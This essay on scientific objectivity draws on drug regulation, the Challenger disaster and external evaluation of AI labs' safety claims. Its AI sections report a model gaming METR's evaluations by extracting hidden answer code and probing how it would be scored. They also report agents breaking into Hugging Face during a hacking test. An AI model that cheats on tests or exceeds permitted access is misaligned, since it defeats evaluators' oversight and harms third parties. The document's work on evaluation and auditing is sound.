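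Some philosophers have wanted scientists to leave all such value judgements to the people who use their findings. Douglas replies that the public can't weigh risks that scientists have removed from view, as the pathologists did with borderline tumours. So even if a regulator sets the threshold, the lab has to disclose the judgements behind its result. Where no law sets a threshold, the lab has to choose one and should say whose losses it counted.

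### Does disagreement about values bring relativism back?

Two people may agree that the probability of an accident is 1% but disagree about whether the accident would be 200 times as bad as the delay or only 50 times. Relativists about values think that each weighting can be right only relative to a moral outlook, and that no outlook is absolutely correct. The disagreement alone doesn't show that relativism is right, since one of the two people may be mistaken about what matters.

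Even if they are right, epistemic relativism doesn't follow. Douglas agrees with Hempel that once people have fixed their background assumptions, values play no part in whether a result supports a hypothesis. A person can therefore be a relativist about how bad an epidemic is and an absolutist about what a trial shows.

But Douglas also thinks values can affect which background assumptions scientists adopt. Countries that assumed dioxin was harmless below a certain dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that assumed no dose was completely safe. If scientists chose between these assumptions based on their values, their conclusions about safety would depend on those values too.

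Scientists can limit this by stating the assumption. Both sides could accept that if there is a harmless dose of dioxin, any amount below it is safe. Scientists can also look for evidence about the assumption. At the invented lab, someone who assumes that the tested version behaves like the final one can compare the two. But comparing the models will not show how many weeks of delay are worth accepting to save a life.

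A critic can usually object to the company that accepts a 10% risk without settling that question. To defend its limit openly, the company would have to say that it counts only a twentieth of the harm an accident would do. That is wrong on most moral views, and few executives would say it in public. If one did, the critic would have to argue with them about morality, but the two could still agree on what the trial had found.

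## How have sociologists identified bias in drug approval and spaceflight decisions?

Sociologists have identified bias in drug approval by finding where scientists departed from their own standards and checking whether the departures kept favouring the manufacturer. This method can mislead an investigator who doesn't know how insiders understood those standards, as nearly happened in the best-known study of the space shuttle Challenger.

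### Abraham's realist programme

The sociologist John Abraham has spent decades studying how companies and governments test medicines. In *Sociology of pharmaceutical development and regulation*, Abraham (2008) argued that a sociologist can't explain a technical claim without assessing whether it is valid. He was disagreeing with many of his colleagues, who treated interests and objectivity as social constructs and thought sociologists should stick to studying how people talk and form networks.

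Suppose a company's scientists say that a drug doesn't harm the liver. If they had run good studies and found no harm, the studies would largely explain the claim. If the studies had found damage, an investigator would need another explanation, such as the company's hopes for sales. She therefore has to look at the studies before she can tell how much of the claim is left for the company's interests to explain. This needn't break the symmetry principle if, as with Michelson and Morley, she uses the evidence available at the time and treats the company's scientists and their critics alike.

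Abraham also thinks people have objective interests, which researchers can check. A drug company has an interest in profit, and patients have an interest in drugs with the best balance of benefit and risk. These interests often coincide, because a drug that works well is easier to sell. An investigator who suspects bias should therefore look at decisions where the interests conflict, such as whether to mention a rare side effect.

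Collins objected that a sociologist who assesses scientific claims must know more science than the scientists. Abraham gives a partial answer in a passage that Douglass (2023) quotes in *Conceptual Tools for the Analysis of Bioeconomic Fairness and Efficiency*. Regulators publicly declare technical standards, whose stated purpose is to protect public health. A sociologist can check scientists' conduct against the standards they were supposed to follow, without developing her own toxicology.

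### Opren and the direction of mistakes

In *Bias in science and medical knowledge*, Abraham (1994) applied this approach to Opren, an arthritis drug that came off the British market in 1982 after reports that patients had died. He looked for inconsistencies in the technical arguments that company and government scientists had made about the drug's safety. He concluded that industrial interests had biased both the evidence that scientists produced and how they interpreted it, possibly at patients' expense. He also found that the scientists who assessed Opren hardly fitted Robert Merton's description of scientists as disinterested and sceptical of every claim.

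Suppose, for example, that a company's toxicologists dismiss a study in which a drug damaged rats' livers, arguing that rats break the drug down differently from people. Later, they cite another study, in which the rats stayed healthy, as evidence that the drug is safe for people. These two judgements are inconsistent, and an investigator can notice this without knowing whether rats are a good guide to the drug's effects on people.

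A single inconsistency could be a slip. Abraham defines bias as a consistent pattern of "technical inconsistencies or contradictions mapped on to a set of social interests", so the investigator has to check which side the inconsistencies favour. Suppose she finds ten, and all favour the company. If each were an honest slip, equally likely to help either side, this would happen about once in a thousand times. But this assumes the slips are independent. If all ten follow from three early decisions, she has only three cases, and three honest slips would all favour the company one time in eight. She could also produce the pattern herself by searching only for inconsistencies that help the company.

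One objection is that the scientists may just have been uncertain. Abraham's definition partly answers this, because uncertainty alone should lead to mistakes in both directions. But scientists who have worked on a drug for years may sincerely believe in it and give it the benefit of every doubt. They would then make the same pattern of mistakes as scientists who were thinking about sales. The pattern would still be a distortion, but it wouldn't show that anyone was dishonest or that money was the cause.

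Another objection is that the investigator needs standards of her own to decide what counts as an inconsistency. The toxicologists might explain that the rats with damaged livers had received a dose a hundred times higher than any patient would take. In *A social science framework for the analysis of health technology regulation*, Abraham argues that research on regulation needs an objectivist form of realism and that relativism defeats itself. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't settle whether the toxicologists contradicted themselves. The investigator has to ask them why they treated the two studies differently and check whether their reason is sound.

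Declared standards may also be too low. Douglass describes research by Abraham and a colleague on how drug companies pressed countries to harmonise their testing rules, so new drugs faced fewer safety checks. A company that fully met the weaker rules would show no inconsistencies. Here, Abraham compares countries and argues that, because some have had fewer drug safety problems than others, injuries aren't simply an unavoidable result of medical progress.

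### Corporate bias

Abraham developed the theory of corporate bias to explain why such patterns recur. In this theory, governments give the drug industry more access to policymaking than any other interest group, and the two work together largely in secret. Douglass writes that the main British, European and American regulators get most or all of their funding from company fees, so the companies are in effect their customers. Abraham thought the problem was especially severe in Britain, where regulators told the public less about their decisions than American regulators did.

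Corporate bias theory resembles regulatory capture theory, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Mulinari and Davis (2020) explain in *The will of Congress?* that corporate bias theorists also examine the wider relationship between business and the state.

In 2007, Alison Edgley challenged Abraham's theory with the British decision to let pharmacies sell a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, without a prescription. She argued that the decision suited the state more clearly than the industry. Abraham replied that his theory had always included the state's interests, particularly in saving money for the National Health Service, and that it predicted just such a decision.

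This reply makes the theory harder to test. If decisions that suit the industry and decisions that suit the state both support it, few decisions can count against it. A better test would be a decision where the two want different things. Companies usually want high drug prices and the health service wants low ones, so the theory would have to predict which side prevails, and when.

### How Relenza won approval

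Mulinari and Davis studied a decision in which the regulator's experts had opposed the company. In late 1998, GlaxoWellcome asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve Relenza, a treatment for influenza. The company had run three main trials. In the Southern Hemisphere trial, patients with confirmed influenza who took Relenza typically felt better 1.5 days sooner than those who took a placebo. In the European trial, they typically felt better 2.5 days sooner.

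The North American trial was the largest, with 777 patients, and its result was weaker. Patients with confirmed influenza improved one day sooner on Relenza (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.5 days), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 7.8% of the time. Michael Elashoff, the FDA's statistical reviewer, tried other tests and measures of recovery, and the trend disappeared in most of them. He also noticed that the North American patients had used almost twice as much ordinary cold medicine as the Europeans. Perhaps Relenza did little for people who were already taking cold medicine.

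On 24 February 1999, the FDA's committee of outside advisers voted 13 to 4 against recommending approval of Relenza. The next day, the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug assured its manufacturer, GlaxoWellcome, that the committee's role was only "advisory". On 2 March, the company complained in a letter that the division's position was "completely at odds with the will of Congress", which had recently passed a law to speed up drug reviews.

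By April, FDA managers were inviting the company "to participate in trying to construct an argument for approvability". They suggested further analyses of the North American data, hoping to find a clearer benefit. Even if a drug does nothing, twenty independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. The FDA's medical reviewer warned that so many analyses had made any significant result unreliable. The new analyses were inconclusive.

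The division's director then described the trial as inconclusive rather than negative. GlaxoWellcome wanted the product label, where doctors read about a drug's effects, to claim a benefit of 1 to 2.5 days. FDA staff refused, and proposed saying that the North American studies "suggested" a benefit of up to one day. They privately called this wording "the most generous statement justifiable". The FDA approved Relenza on 26 July.

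### Testing the rival explanations

Mulinari and Davis used process tracing to explain the approval. In this method, the investigator works out what should have happened at each stage of a decision if each rival explanation were true, then checks this against the record. Missing evidence can also count against an explanation if the explanation implies that the evidence should be there.

The sociologists read the FDA's medical and statistical reviews, the transcript of the advisers' meeting, memos of meetings and phone calls, and the approved label. The memos were especially useful because officials wrote them as events unfolded, whereas reviewers wrote part of their reviews after the vote. The table lists the main explanations.

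| Why the FDA might have approved Relenza | What we would expect to find | What Mulinari and Davis found |
|---|---|---|
| To meet a public health need | Officials expected real benefits, above all for the patients most at risk | They expected little benefit and didn't recommend the drug for high-risk patients |
| Fear of a pandemic | Experts put this fear ahead of their doubts, and the FDA approved the drug to stop the virus spreading | The advisers discussed pandemics and still voted no, and the approval covered only the treatment of uncomplicated influenza |
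| Pressure from patients | Patient groups campaigned for the drug | No major campaign |
| Belief in consumer choice | A clear label that would help doctors and patients to decide | A vague and ambiguous label |
| Protecting the FDA's reputation | Officials gave way to whoever could damage it most | They overrode their scientific advisers while Congress was pressing the agency to help industry |
| Capture or corporate bias | Managers helped the company to get past the objections of FDA experts | They suggested analyses and negotiated a generous label |

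Mulinari and Davis reject the first four explanations as main causes, though they think some of them gave managers convenient things to say. They keep the last two, which overlap. An agency might help a company in order to protect itself from Congress, and the Relenza documents aren't enough to fully distinguish that motive from a habit of putting industry first.

The advisers' vote shows that fear of a pandemic didn't persuade them, but the managers who overruled them may have been more frightened. The limits on the approval are better evidence that fear didn't drive the decision, because managers who wanted a defence against a pandemic would have had reason to approve Relenza for prevention.

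The company's letter can't have created the managers' willingness to approve the drug, although it may have strengthened it. Five days before the letter, the director had told GlaxoWellcome that the vote was only advisory, and FDA staff had discussed wording for the label even before the vote. Mulinari and Davis point to pressure on the agency that had been building since Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. In a 2003 government survey, 18% of FDA physicians and scientists reported pressure to recommend approval despite their reservations. This makes pressure over Relenza more plausible, but doesn't show that there was any.

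The managers had some respectable reasons for approval. Two of the three trials were positive, and the medical reviewer wrote that someone could construct a rationale for either decision. The division also argued for consistency, since the FDA had approved two older influenza drugs on slim evidence. Mulinari and Davis answer that standards had risen since then. But the managers held firm on some points, such as refusing to let the company claim a benefit of up to 2.5 days, so any bias had limits.

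The memos don't establish whether Relenza works. The label's figure of up to one day came from patients with confirmed influenza, but doctors had no quick test for influenza, so they would prescribe Relenza based on symptoms alone. Among everyone in the North American trial, the benefit was half a day, with a confidence interval from half a day worse to one day better. This is weak support for prescribing the drug to Americans with flu-like symptoms, though it doesn't show that the drug was useless. After pooling the trials of Relenza and its competitor Tamiflu, Cochrane researchers concluded in 2014 that earlier accounts had overstated how well the drugs worked.

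### Why the Challenger launch wasn't misconduct

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed, and hot gas had escaped. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching in such cold weather, but NASA's managers went ahead. A presidential commission learned that gas had been damaging O-rings for years. It concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had broken safety rules.

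Most people took this to mean that the managers had knowingly gambled. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a rule when they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty. She initially assumed the model was right and wanted an example of misconduct to compare with corporate crime. Ten years later, she published the opposite conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

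In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she changed her mind. She had chosen the three most controversial apparent rule violations to study in depth, but in the thirteenth month of her research she discovered that all three complied with NASA's rules.

The commission had been angry, for example, that a manager repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, which its members took to mean that he had ignored an order not to fly. But at NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed the review. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find engineers describing O-ring erosion as an "acceptable risk". Vaughan found the same phrase in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle. NASA's procedures required engineers to decide before each launch whether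 the risks they couldn't remove were acceptable.

When a shuttle came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. After the next flight went well, they used that conclusion as the standard for judging the next damaged ring. NASA's standards slipped in small steps, and by 1986 it was accepting damage that it would not have accepted in 1977. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

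She gives three causes. The engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to share a belief that the joints were safe as they accepted one anomaly after another. They also saw tight budgets and schedules as a normal part of engineering. And the organisation hid how serious the problem was from people who might have stopped the flights. Day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

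On this account, pressure to launch affected what seemed reasonable, without anyone having to weigh lives against the schedule. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. If the parachutes failed, NASA lost expensive boosters in the sea, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings", which had no serious economic consequences. He broke no rule and hid nothing, but his account still describes a distortion, because the attention he gave each problem depended on the money at stake.

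### Challenges to Vaughan's account

Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return encouraged the agency to fly with damaged O-rings again. Vaughan replies that nobody thought they were gambling, since engineers relied on tests and calculations as well as on earlier flights. This answers the accusation of recklessness, but not Feynman's point that safe returns were weak evidence of safety. Shuttles with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would still complete 24 flights safely 38% of the time, and NASA had flown only 24 before the Challenger disaster. The engineers could have been sincere and still had too little evidence that the joints were safe.

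Following the rules doesn't rule out calculation either, since a manager could complete every form for a waiver and privately regard the flight as a gamble. Vaughan has better evidence: the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had judged the joints acceptable in their own earlier analyses, and had agreed with their managers at the time. Eagerness to launch seems an unlikely explanation for the managers' view when the engineers most worried about safety had shared it.

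Much of her evidence about what people believed comes from testimony and interviews after the accident, when they had good reason to present themselves as honest. She could check some of it against risk assessments that engineers wrote before each launch, but those assessments record official conclusions and may leave out private doubts.

Gradual acceptance also explains the final evening less well than the years before it, because the engineers objected that evening. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to persuade managers that the flight was unsafe. So the managers were using the equivalent of a permissive release rule. Vaughan's history explains why the managers found the objection unconvincing, but it doesn't show that they were right to put the burden of proof on the engineers.

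The same pattern may have recurred in the decisions that led to the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Vaughan discusses these decisions in a preface to the 2015 edition of her book.

Which remedies would work depends on whether Vaughan is right. Heavier penalties might deter managers who weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct, but they would do little to change the minds of people who think they are following the rules. She cites a review that found signs of people carefully weighing costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies. For problems like the O-rings, she would rather change the conditions in which people judge risk.

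### A procedure for other cases

An investigator could combine these methods in five steps:

1. Reconstruct the standards in force at the time, how they had changed, and what insiders meant by them.
2. Look for departures from those standards, and ask the people responsible to explain each one.
3. Check whether the departures consistently favour one side, searching equally hard for those that favour the other.
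4. Work out what each rival explanation predicts, and compare the predictions with records from the time.
5. Judge the technical claim separately, on the evidence for it.

The history of the standards matters because someone who examined a single shuttle launch might find no departure from them. She would see the drift only by comparing the damage NASA accepted in 1985 with what it would have accepted in 1977.

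At the invented lab, the investigator might begin with a written rule that trials must use the "final" model. If everyone there used "final" for any version that had finished its main training, the manager who refused the testers' request broke no rule, although the rule may have been a poor one. If he did break it, she would look at his earlier launches. Four refusals that each kept a launch on time would form a pattern, but a much less convincing one if he had also delayed two launches to repeat a trial.

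She would then compare explanations for his refusal. If the contract explains it, she would expect him to have been more willing to allow extra testing when no customer was waiting. If he refused because he thought the two versions were nearly identical, she would expect him to have refused with or without a deadline, and perhaps to have told someone why. Under either explanation, somebody would still have to test the final model.

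AI labs are harder to study this way than the FDA or NASA. Mulinari and Davis could compare the Relenza label with the FDA's requirement that labels be clear and accurate, but AI has no settled testing standards. Since labs write and revise their own policies, an investigator may not find a standard definite enough to show that a lab departed from it. She could compare how the lab treated one model with how it treated earlier ones, or borrow a standard from drug research, though the lab may say that standard doesn't apply to AI.

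A sociologist studying AI development will also have fewer documents. No regulator approves frontier models as the FDA approves drugs, so there is no public file of reviews, minutes and phone memos. Vaughan could use more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents because a presidential commission, created only because seven people had died, had the power to demand them. An outsider studying an AI release usually starts from the system card. Like the Relenza label, the card gives the final wording. Someone with only the label would have read that Relenza might shorten influenza by up to a day, but would not have learned that the FDA considered this the most generous claim it could make.

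## How can outsiders tell which safety claims are well supported?

An outsider can call a safety claim well supported if somebody ran a test that would probably have exposed the danger and critics independent of the lab have had a fair chance to find fault with that test. For many claims about frontier models, outsiders can't see enough to know whether this happened, and they should say so.

### Objectivity that depends on other people

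The philosopher Helen Longino agrees with SSK that knowledge is social, but she thinks this is what makes objectivity possible. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. The invented lab's trial, for example, supports its announcement only if the final model behaves like the earlier version. People rarely notice their own assumptions, so they need critics who don't share them. Longino set out four conditions for effective criticism, which she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

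1. Critics have recognised venues for their objections, such as journals and review meetings.
2. Objections get uptake, which means that people change their views or methods when a good objection calls for it.
3. Critics and the people they criticise share some public standards, so that an objection is more than a difference of taste.
4. Intellectual authority is equal but "tempered". Nobody's view prevails because of wealth or rank, though people who know more about a subject may carry more weight on it.

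The two testers at the invented lab could take their objection only to their manager, and his rank was enough to settle it. That is a poor way to arrive at a safety claim under Longino's conditions.

These conditions apply to a community, not to any single claim, so a community could meet all four and still be wrong. Likewise, the lab's model could be harmless even though the manager overruled everyone. A company could also abuse the second condition by raising new objections for years and complaining that nobody had taken them up, so that condition has to apply to critics too. If the lab compared the two versions of its model and found no difference, the testers would have to offer a new argument or agree.

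In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), Sandra Harding argued that the usual ways of removing bias, such as having a second team repeat an experiment, remove only the values on which researchers differ. If both teams share a blind spot, repeating the experiment won't remove it. She proposed "strong objectivity" instead, in which researchers start from the lives of people whom institutions usually ignore and examine themselves as critically as they examine anything else.

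A nurse on an infectious diseases ward might ask the invented lab what happens when an amateur follows the model's advice, fails to make a weapon, and infects his family. The lab's threshold depends on how good the volunteers' plans were, so nobody there had asked about failed attempts that are still dangerous.

Harding accepted that people's beliefs reflect their circumstances, but argued that we can still judge some beliefs to be better than others. Her claim that research is less distorted when it starts from the lives of marginalised people remains controversial, because people who are ignored can still be wrong. The claim is easier to defend as advice about where to look for missing questions. The nurse can point out the danger of a failed attempt, but someone still has to find out how large that danger is.

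### Would the test have found the problem?

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false. This standard doesn't require a starting probability, unlike the earlier calculation of how far to trust a lab's word.

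Suppose the range of 1.1 to 2.3 from the invented lab's trial is a 95% confidence interval. If the model had exactly doubled the volunteers' scores, about 88% of such trials would have given a ratio above the 1.6 that the lab observed. The claim that the ratio is below 2 has therefore passed a fairly severe test, but a model right at the threshold would still produce a ratio of 1.6 or lower about 12% of the time. The same trial tests the claim that the ratio is below 2.5 more severely (99%) and the claim that it is below 1.8 less severely (73%).

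A test should be more severe when a mistake would do more harm, so people with different values may disagree about whether 88% is enough. The figure itself doesn't depend on their values, but it does depend on which model the volunteers used. A trial of an earlier version can't detect a danger that arose in the last weeks of training.

Tests of the final version have the opposite weakness, because they can miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often received only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators who received only the final version couldn't have caught this incident, however careful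 they were, because it arose much earlier in development.

A test may also be too blunt. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey's most important question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic also followed up with the five people whose answers implied more risk, but not with the others.

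METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. A critic who refutes a lab's argument should therefore check whether anyone else has a better one before calling the conclusion unsupported.

### Five questions for a safety claim

Mayo's account works only for errors that somebody has thought of, and Longino's and Harding's accounts are about how people come to think of them. Together, the three accounts suggest five questions, which the table applies to the invented lab's announcement that its model is below the danger threshold.

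| Question | What an outsider would find at the invented lab |
|---|---|
| Severity: would the test probably have found the danger? | Only fairly probably, and the volunteers used an earlier version |
| Disclosure: can outsiders see the method, the results and what the lab left out? | No, the lab published only its conclusion |
| Independence: has anyone who doesn't need the lab's goodwill run or checked the test? | No |
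| Stability: would other reasonable analyses give the same answer? | Perhaps not, if stricter or looser marking of borderline plans moved the ratio past 2 |
| Response: what did the lab do when somebody objected? | The manager refused, and nobody repeated the trial |

These questions don't produce a score. The severity of the test matters most, because a test can be excellent even if the lab runs it in secret and ignores everyone who complains about it. The other four questions help outsiders judge how severe the test was.

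Independent checking is rare even in published research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Its pilot study covered ten papers on AI alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is small and only one person classified the papers, but the upper limit of the confidence interval for the share with independent checks is 28%.

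### One model and three time horizons

The fourth question is the most likely to suggest relativism, because reasonable analysts sometimes get very different answers from the same data. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

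GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also slipped programs into its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

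| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. After discarding the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

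Part of the disagreement arises because the scoring rules measure different things. An employer who wants properly written software wants to know what the model achieves within the rules, so she would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do by any means would be wrong to treat a successful trick as evidence of inability. But a trick that exploits a bug in METR's test may not work elsewhere, so counting every trick as a success could exaggerate the model's abilities.

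Once people have chosen a scoring rule, they can't choose what follows from it. If a commentator says that the model can't handle tasks that take a person an hour, all three estimates contradict him, including the lowest, whose interval starts at five hours. He could object that METR may have counted some undetected cheating as success, but he would need evidence that it missed a great deal. If another commentator says that the horizon is less than a day, the data neither support nor refute her claim. The standard method gives a figure below 24 hours, but its interval extends to 40 hours, and the other two estimates are far higher.

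METR also concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend would have looked the same whether or not this model was an exception, so it is weak evidence on that question. The test scores probably would have been different if the model were an exception, so they matter more, and an outsider should ask how far METR could check them.

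Sometimes every analysis gives a result in the same direction, but the size varies. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. All of these are above 1, so the evidence favours some acceleration. But 1.1 is close to no change, and a newspaper that reports a doubling as an established fact hides how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis.

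### Ratings of the labs' safety frameworks

Outsiders can read AI companies' safety frameworks and at least compare what they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies can't dismiss all the missing commitments as impractical.

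All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, which makes their promises hard to break. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

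These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring requires judgement. Three of them had helped to write the risk management scheme they used as a benchmark, and a lab might reasonably ask why a young industry should meet it. But they published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a lab that disputes a score can point to the passage it thinks they misread. This meets Longino's conditions much better than a bare ranking would.

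A low score means that outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company kept its word, because its commitment was too vague to compare with a release decision. It isn't evidence that a model is dangerous.

### From audits to embedded evaluators

Somebody needs access to a lab's internal information to check what it has done. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors examine labs' confidential records and publish conclusions the public can rely on, much as financial auditors do. They want auditors to choose their own tests instead of repeating the company's, and to examine how a lab makes decisions as well as how its models behave. An audit's findings would expire when the model or its safeguards changed enough to invalidate them.

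Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They describe the first as the peak of current practice, though auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Many of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain work if labs adopted the proposal, so readers have reason to look closely at their claim that publishing more information wouldn't be enough. Their main argument is that some details could help criminals or competitors, which readers can assess without trusting the authors.

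In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. The companies have since kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing Anthropic's account of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

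OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce will have six weeks to study how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

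Critics say this isn't the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but readers can check this objection against the published terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

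These restrictions matter most for the kind of evidence a sociologist collects. At the invented lab, an assessor with full access to the model but not to staff messages could repeat the biology trial properly. She might never learn that two testers had asked to do the same and their manager had refused.

Time also limits what outsiders can check. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

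### Evaluators who need the labs

A lab may refuse further access to an evaluator that criticises it too harshly. The evaluator may also depend on the lab for money or permission to publish, and each kind of dependence weakens its reports as evidence in a different way.

Money is the most familiar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since the main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.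 METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report but used computing credit that the company supplied.

A developer's power to block publication is less familiar and harder to reason about. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of the February risk report.

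A favourable report can still be informative when the lab could have vetoed it, depending on what else the public knows. The outside tester described earlier clears 95% of models below the danger threshold and 10% of the others. If the lab can block only her unfavourable reports, her favourable ones still raise a reader's probability that the model is below the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90. If the reader knows that she examined the model and then published nothing, that probability should drop to about 0.05. Readers can draw this inference only if they know about the review, so it was valuable that Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that one was under way.

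Suppose the lab secretly hires three such testers and publishes a favourable report if it gets at least one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one clears a dangerous model is 27%, and the reader's probability should be only 0.79. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The calculation also assumes that testers write what they think. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back might give the lab the benefit of the doubt. If she cleared 30% of dangerous models instead of 10%, even a single open review would raise the probability only to 0.76.

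An evaluator's record can show whether it is willing to disagree with the company it evaluates. METR told the public that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator afraid to offend would probably have left that out. These reports are good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic, though outsiders can't know what METR might have found with more access.

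None of these evaluators can stop a release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that at most labs, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. This limits what evaluators can do about a dangerous model, but it doesn't make their findings less reliable.

### When nobody outside can judge

METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is hard for outsiders to judge because METR had excellent access but its readers have very little. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, perhaps about 80% of it, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

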